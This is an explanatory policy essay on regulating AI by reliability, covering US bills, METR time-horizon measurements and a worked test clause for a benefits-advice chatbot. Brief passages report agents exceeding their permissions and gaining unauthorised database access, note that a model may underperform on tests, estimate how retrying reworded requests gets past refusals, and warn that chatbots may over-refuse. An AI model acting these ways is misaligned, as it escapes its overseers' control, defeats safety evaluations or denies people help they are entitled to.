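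*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two proposals from the weeks since then that go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release any advanced model. Like the rule for new medicines, this avoids guesswork if the bill clearly defines "advanced". The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the House of Representatives, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability is the closest any of these proposals comes to penalising unreliable behaviour, but it would apply only after the harm had occurred.

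Both bills, and Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act, would let the government block dangerous models. A dangerous model can be reliable. India's clause, for example, would not have required permission for a finished model that could break into any bank on request and never failed.

### When reliability adds to the danger

Developers' safety policies treat reliability as part of the danger. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, listed among its cyber risks the automated discovery and "reliable exploitation" of critical software flaws before defenders could fix them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 set its highest cyber threshold at a model that could find and exploit such flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention". This threshold doesn't mention reliability but implies it, because a model that keeps getting stuck needs human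 help.

Some laws rely on these policies. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require large developers to publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model has a dangerous capability. A developer that wrote "reliably" into a threshold would have more duties as its model improved, whereas a rule against unreliable models would give it fewer.

Small gains in reliability can make a large difference to an attacker. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 independent steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack in 12% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 82%.

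But an attacker who can retry easily does not need a reliable model. With 20 independent attempts, the first model has about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once. If every failed attempt alerts the victim or uses up materials that are hard to replace, the success rate of a single attempt matters much more. A threshold that covered only reliable models would therefore be too lenient for password guessing, but might be reasonable for an attack that can be tried only once.

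The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have federal evaluators test whether a model can carry out AI research autonomously, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. The evaluators could also ask developers how much AI-driven work is completed without human review. That amount should rise with reliability, because a company will leave more work unreviewed as it comes to trust the model.

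### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

The evaluation organisation METR measures capability in a way that explicitly includes a success rate. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model should complete with a given probability. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. It then runs each model on every task six times and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those probabilities.

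In December 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon, the length of expert task it could complete half the time, at about 4 hours 49 minutes (*Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*). Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. A law covering every model that could do an hour's expert work would therefore have applied to Opus 4.5 if it required a 50% success rate, but not if it required 80%.

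METR's curve is logistic, so the chance of completing a task of length t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply the curve falls. The two published figures imply that b is about 0.58, which we can use to roughly estimate horizons for stricter success rates.

| Required success rate | Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
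| 90% | About 7 minutes (calculated) |
| 99% | About 7 seconds (calculated) |

The last row is only illustrative. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But the calculation shows how much the horizon depends on the percentage a drafter chooses.

A 50% horizon also does not mean that a model has an even chance on each task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone planning an attack would want to know which third a task fell into, which the horizon does not show.

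The newest models are too capable for METR's current tasks to measure well. METR has warned since May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that these tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The results have also become more sensitive to statistical choices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. If a law regulated models with horizons above 9 hours, a statistical correction of that size could exempt a model by lowering its measured horizon from 10 hours to 8.

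Capability tests therefore measure the danger more directly than a count of operations does, but assessors will agree on the results only if the law or a regulator specifies the tasks, the tools and the success rate. The table applies the five tests of a coherent trigger.

| Test | Training compute | Measured capability | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates models | Yes, though most new frontier models may end up above the line | Yes, until models outgrow the tasks | Yes, in principle |
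| Assessors agree | Mostly | If the method is fixed | Often not |
| Known before release | Yes, even before training | Yes, with enough testing | Only as a forecast |
| Tracks the harm | Loosely | Fairly well for misuse | Directly |
| Resists evasion | Relabelling fails, but a developer can stop just below the line | Relabelling fails, but a model may underperform in tests | Relabelling fails, but a developer can dispute the forecast |

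### Erratic behaviour in powerful agents

Unreliability, as well as reliability, can make powerful models more dangerous. An agent that usually follows its instructions but occasionally ignores them can do serious damage without any attacker. *Trust but Verify* notes that models have already exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

A regulator needs to know both how capable and how reliable an agent is, because the same failure rate can be tolerable in one agent and alarming in another. Suppose an agent stays within its permissions in 99.99% of jobs, and companies give it a million jobs a day. It will exceed its permissions about 100 times a day. If it can only rearrange calendars, people will miss some meetings, but if it can break into databases, any of those 100 failures could be a crime.

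The FRONTIER Act partly reflects this in its list of "critical safety incidents", which developers must be ready to identify and respond to. The list includes any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Under SB 53, loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The federal version would give officials earlier warning of erratic behaviour, but it leaves more room for argument about what "loss of control" means.

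Reliability also matters for safeguards. A developer may train a model that could explain how to make a biological weapon and rely on it to refuse requests for that information. If it refuses 999 out of 1,000 such requests, someone who tries 1,000 different wordings has about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming the attempts are independent. A compute or capability threshold can identify which models need these safeguards, and officials would then have to test how reliably the safeguards work.

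## How a reliability clause could be drafted

Officials can write a test for a safeguard because it has one function, which is to refuse certain requests. They could also write one for a chatbot with a specific function, such as telling people which state benefits they can claim. Wrong answers about benefits cost people money, and experts can check most answers against published rules.

The table gives a possible clause for a benefits chatbot, with illustrative numbers. The UK government already runs a somewhat broader chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about public services from official guidance. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) announced its launch in the government's app on 14 May 2026. Its developers have had to settle many of the questions that such a clause would raise.

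| Part | Illustrative term |
|---|---|
| Regulated system | Any chatbot that a provider offers to the public for advice on eligibility for listed benefits, including its model, instructions, documents, search tools and filters |
| Serious error | An answer likely to make someone miss a benefit, claim one wrongly or miss a deadline |
| Questions | 1,000 from a secret bank that an independent public body holds |
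| Limit on serious errors | 3% of questions, with 95% confidence |
| Minimum of useful answers | 70% of questions, with 95% confidence |
| Tester | An independent laboratory that the regulator assigns |
| Consequence | Full release, limited release or no release |
| Retest | After a new model, a major change to the instructions or tools, or a change in benefit law, and at least once a year |

### The system and its errors

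The clause covers the whole system because the parts around a model greatly affect its answers. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* tests general models on SNAP, the US food benefit. On average, the models met 28% of the experts' criteria when they had to answer immediately without searching the web, and 58% when they could search and ask follow-up questions. The tester therefore has to use the version the public gets and play a claimant who can answer the chatbot's questions. Some tests should also continue an old conversation, since *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) tells users that clearing earlier messages makes answers more accurate.

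Drafters then need to decide which errors count. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), GOV.UK Chat is 90% accurate, but assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published government content. Many of the remaining 10% just leave part of the question unanswered. A legal limit should therefore separate omissions from outright mistakes by the damage they could do.

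The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, gives two examples of errors that would clearly count as serious. One model's answer to a pregnant woman wrongly described the Sure Start Maternity Grant as available in Scotland. Another model's answer included a made-up condition for Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people raising a child whose parents have died. That error could stop an eligible person from claiming.

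*The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), by LITRG, a group that explains tax to people on low incomes, describes a harder case. LITRG asked GOV.UK Chat whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to give back their winter heating payment. The chatbot answered "No", although the rule depends on total taxable income, and only later suggested checking the threshold. A clause could settle such cases by counting it as a serious error when a response opens with a definite answer that depends on a fact the chatbot hasn't asked for.

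### Who holds the questions

China lets providers write their own test questions, which makes the test easy to game. An independent body should write them instead and keep them secret. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) is a partial example. Its 22,066 questions and answers about UK government services are split into three public sets and one private set. A language model generated the answers from official pages, and the team expects the benchmark to go out of date almost immediately as those pages change.

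For a legal test, experts would have to check each answer and correct the question bank whenever benefit law changed. For *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), two specialists confirmed every answer in a set of 770 SNAP questions. The mix of subjects should reflect what people actually ask, and the about 26,000 questions from GOV.UK Chat's two pilots would be a good starting point.

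### The pass calculation

Suppose the tester asks 1,000 unrelated questions. A chatbot whose true rate of serious errors is exactly 3% would make about 30. It has a 3.3% chance of making 20 or fewer and a 5.2% chance of making 21 or fewer. The clause allows at most a 5% chance of such a chatbot passing by luck, so the pass mark is 20 errors or fewer. The same chatbot has a 4.4% chance of making 40 or more, so a tester who counts 40 has good evidence that the true rate is above 3%.

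| Serious errors in 1,000 | What the test shows | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | The rate is below 3% | Full release |
| 21–39 | Inconclusive | At most 5,000 users until a retest |
| 40 or more | The rate is above 3% | No release for benefits advice |

A chatbot with a true rate of 1.5% has about a 92% chance of full release at the first attempt. At 2%, the chance falls to about 56%, even though the chatbot meets the legal limit. The middle band reduces the consequences of such bad luck for the provider, but the clause would also need to limit retests.

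The second condition excludes chatbots that refuse too many questions. It requires at least 725 useful answers out of 1,000, enough to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 70%. GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If 90% of those answers are accurate, it answers about 79% of in-scope questions accurately and would probably meet this condition.

The grading has to be very accurate, because wrongly marking 2% of good answers as serious errors would use up the whole allowance. The AI judge that Vals AI uses agreed with experts on only 80.6% of criteria. Having two specialists each spend five minutes on every answer would take about 167 hours in total and cost about £6,700 at £40 an hour.

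### Who chooses the 3%

No calculation can establish that 3% is the right limit. If the chatbot answers 100,000 questions a month, it could make 3,000 serious errors and still comply. A legislature might accept that if most of its users would otherwise get no help, but not if they would have called a competent adviser.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that regulators are the most legitimate people to set such limits. They also see an advantage in setting a limit before seeing the results, because companies have an incentive to decide afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable. In practice, AI companies have mostly set their own limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that one provider had consulted the public or sought guidance from regulators on what level of risk is acceptable.

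Koessler and colleagues advise against basing a release decision on a risk threshold alone, because estimates of catastrophic AI risk are so unreliable. This objection is weaker for benefits advice, where testers can count errors directly. But an error count doesn't establish that the test resembles real use. The provider could argue that it does in a safety case, like those California requires for driverless cars. Koessler and colleagues suggest safety cases as a way for regulators to examine a company's risk estimates.

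For the benefits chatbot, the provider would have to explain in its safety case why the test questions resemble the public's, how it knows that users get the version the laboratory tested, and how it will find errors after release. The regulator could then refuse a chatbot that scored well on the test if its safety case was unconvincing, for example because the provider planned to offer it in Welsh but the laboratory had tested it only in English.

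### Keeping the tester independent

Outside evaluators usually examine advanced AI models when a company invites or pays them. Either way, the company controls the terms, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators "employee-like" privileges, but tensions soon arose over publishing the findings.

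*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators should at least keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and refuse payment that depends on the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would add cooling-off periods for staff who move between an auditor and a company it audits, and limits on selling that company other services. Publishing drafts can help too. When Anthropic planned changes to a risk report, the evaluator METR (2026) published both its original review and its updated one, and explained the differences.

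Under the benefits clause, the regulator would assign the laboratory and pay it from a levy on providers, so that no provider could choose a lenient one. The laboratory would publish every result. If the government runs the chatbot, the regulator also has a conflict of interest, so a body that answers to parliament, such as a national audit office, should choose the laboratory and keep the test questions.

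### Three products

The clause works well for an imaginary chatbot that a company sells only for benefits advice. Suppose it gives 850 useful answers, makes 16 serious errors and 34 minor ones, and declines 100 questions. It passes both conditions and goes on full release. The chatbot has to take the test again if the company later switches it to a new model.

The second product is a general assistant that people use for recipes, homework and sometimes questions about benefits. Its developer doesn't offer it for benefits advice, so the clause doesn't apply. If the clause applied to any assistant that answers a benefits question, it would cover almost every assistant, and the same reasoning would soon require tests for tenancy law and medicine. The law could instead cover assistants that receive more than a set number of benefits questions, but the developer would have to classify private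 conversations to count those questions.

If a city council puts the same assistant on its benefits page, the council becomes the provider and has to get its version tested. If that version makes 45 serious errors, the council can't use it for benefits advice, but the assistant can still help residents with library opening times. It would have to decline benefits questions, which are not always easy to identify. For example, "My hours got cut, what should I do?" may be about benefits, employment law or both.

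The third product is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and adapt. A charity that turns it into a public benefits chatbot has to pass the test, and one charity may pass while another fails with the same model. The clause doesn't cover a person who runs the model on a laptop and asks it about housing benefit, because nobody is offering that person a service.

| Situation | Who must pass | Outcome |
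|---|---|---|
| Benefits chatbot | The company selling it | Full release |
| General assistant on its own website | Nobody | Untested |
| General assistant on a council's benefits page | The council | No benefits advice |
| Open-weight model in a charity's chatbot | The charity | Depends on the charity's version |
| Open-weight model on a private laptop | Nobody | Untested |

### A fixed minimum or a declared rate

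The worked clause sets a fixed minimum. Governments have used such minimums for human services too, but a service that misses one need not close. In 2005 the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the Social Security Administration's telephone agents had not met the agency's accuracy standard. Closing the phone line would have left callers with no answers. An AI provider that misses the minimum could also keep its chatbot running but limit it to the subjects it handles well.

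A fixed minimum is hard on small firms because the test costs about the same for 500 users as for 5 million. It also gives providers little reason to report faults, since a report could trigger a retest.

The law could instead let each provider declare its own error rate and have a laboratory audit the figure. If a provider declares serious errors on at most 2% of questions and the laboratory finds them on 60 of 1,000, the declaration was almost certainly false. A small firm could enter the market if it truthfully declared an error rate of 8%, and a council could decide whether that was good enough. The provider would also have to declare its rate of useful answers.

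The case of GOV.UK Chat suggests that providers should declare rates by subject. LITRG's tests suggested that the chatbot's accuracy on tax was below the official 90%. The official figure could still be right, since it covers all topics and rests on a larger sample, but someone with a tax question needs the figure for tax. For a general assistant, declared rates work only if the law requires the developer to declare one for benefits, because otherwise the developer could choose not to. An open-weight developer could declare a rate for its model with specified instructions and documents, but anyone who changed those would need to measure the rate again.

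### Comparison with the human service

A chatbot that makes some errors may still be better than the service it replaces. Comparing the two is attractive because it accounts for human mistakes, which can be very common. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites an estimate that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect.

But the human baseline depends heavily on how researchers score the answers. GAO (2004) made 420 test calls to the helpline for Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, and got accurate answers to 61%, inaccurate answers to 29% and no answer to the rest. For *Accuracy of Medicare Information Provided by State Health Insurance Assistance Programs*, Dugan, Peterson and colleagues (2025) sent mystery shoppers to free Medicare counsellors. On average, 40% of answers were accurate and complete, 34% were accurate but incomplete, 18%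 had no real substance and 7% were wrong. A chatbot that gave accurate and complete answers to 65% of the same questions and wrong answers to 10% would give more complete answers than the counsellors but more wrong ones. It would also be easier to reach, since 40% of the attempted consultations were never completed, often because nobody called back.

The choice of questions matters just as much. Caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' experiment got 49% right, and a real chatbot built for caseworkers scored 85% on the study's questions. The comparison favors the chatbot, because the questions were deliberately hard and the researchers had asked the caseworkers not to use Google or other tools.

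If staff will keep doing the work with the chatbot's help, the test should measure how well they perform with it. Suggestions from the most accurate simulated chatbots raised caseworkers' average score by 27 percentage points, but incorrect suggestions cut their accuracy on easy questions by two thirds.

A small firm could not afford mystery-shopper studies, so the government would have to publish the baseline. Agencies would then have to disclose their own error rates, which may embarrass them. This design also doesn't suit the other two products, because neither replaces a particular human service.

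### Staged release with a stop rule

GOV.UK Chat reached the public in stages, with a web pilot of 10,136 users and then a four-week app trial with 641. A law could require a similar staged release and add a rule for pausing it. Suppose a benefits chatbot starts with 5,000 users, specialists grade a random 300 answers each week, and the provider must pause the service if the specialists find 10 or more serious errors. A chatbot that makes serious errors in 6% of its answers would have about a 99% chance of being paused in the first week.

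Repeated checks also flag some good products. A chatbot with an error rate of 1.5% has a 1.6% chance of being paused in any one week, but about a 35% chance of being paused at least once over six months. The regulator could reduce these false alarms by checking a second sample before ordering a pause.

A stop rule based on users' complaints would be cheaper, but it would penalise providers that make complaining easy. Random sampling avoids that problem, and the law could also protect providers that promptly report their own errors. Refusals produce few incidents, so the rule would need to track useful answers as well. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reasonably prefers a partial answer, or none, to a misleading one, but a provider under threat of closure might refuse to answer far more often than it should.

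The developer of a general assistant with millions of users could still introduce a new benefits feature in stages. A charity can pause its own chatbot, but an open-weight developer can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

| Design | Small firms | Over-refusal | Honest disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum | High fixed cost | Needs a minimum of useful answers | Admitting faults may bring a retest |
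| Declared rate with audits | Can sell a modest product honestly | Needs a declared rate of useful answers | Rewards accurate claims |
| Human comparison | Need a public baseline | Depends on how the baseline treats non-answers | Exposes the agency's errors too |
| Staged release | Cheap start, then regular grading costs | Needs a check on useful answers | Complaint-based rules discourage reporting |

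The fixed minimum and staged release work well together for the benefits chatbot, and the worked clause combines them in its middle band. A declared rate would be better where wrong answers do little damage or where nobody can agree on a minimum.

### The case for a minimum at model level

All four designs leave most of the work to deployers, the organisations that put a model to use. A charity that builds a benefits chatbot didn't train the model, can't inspect its training data and may not know when the supplier changes it. It can find wrong answers but often can't fix their cause. If 500 organisations each spent £6,700 on testing chatbots built on the same model, they would spend £3.35 million in total and find many of the same faults. The developer could find those faults once and correct them for everyone. A minimum standard for the model itself would also cover the general assistant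 and the open-weight model, which the worked clause only partly covers.

However, a model's score when tested alone is a poor guide to how the finished product will perform. In Vals AI's study from June 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.8 without search or follow-up questions (37.9% to 36.6%), but Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher with both (68.1% to 59.5%). A minimum of 30% for the model alone would have excluded MiniMax-M3, which scored 26.9% without search or follow-up questions but 64.1% with them, the second-highest score of the 12 models.

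Deployers can also test a model's behaviour without having built it. The Government Digital Service tried a range of models, including open-source ones, and chose the one that gave the most accurate answers at an acceptable speed. A small charity has far fewer resources, but the law could help by requiring developers to identify each version of a model, give notice before changing or withdrawing it, publish test results by subject, and tell deployers about known faults. A public body could also offer the 1,000-question test at a subsidised price.

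The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to give some information to companies that build on those models. Voluntary disclosure is less dependable. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that developers have been uneven in adopting documents that set out a model's intended uses and limitations.

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds for developers may be especially justified where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no downstream company could be held responsible for it. A benefits chatbot usually harms people one at a time, and a council or charity is responsible for it. Information duties on the developer and a test of the finished chatbot would probably protect its claimants better than a minimum reliability standard for the model. These measures would do little for someone using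 an open-weight model on a laptop, because there is no deployer to run the test.
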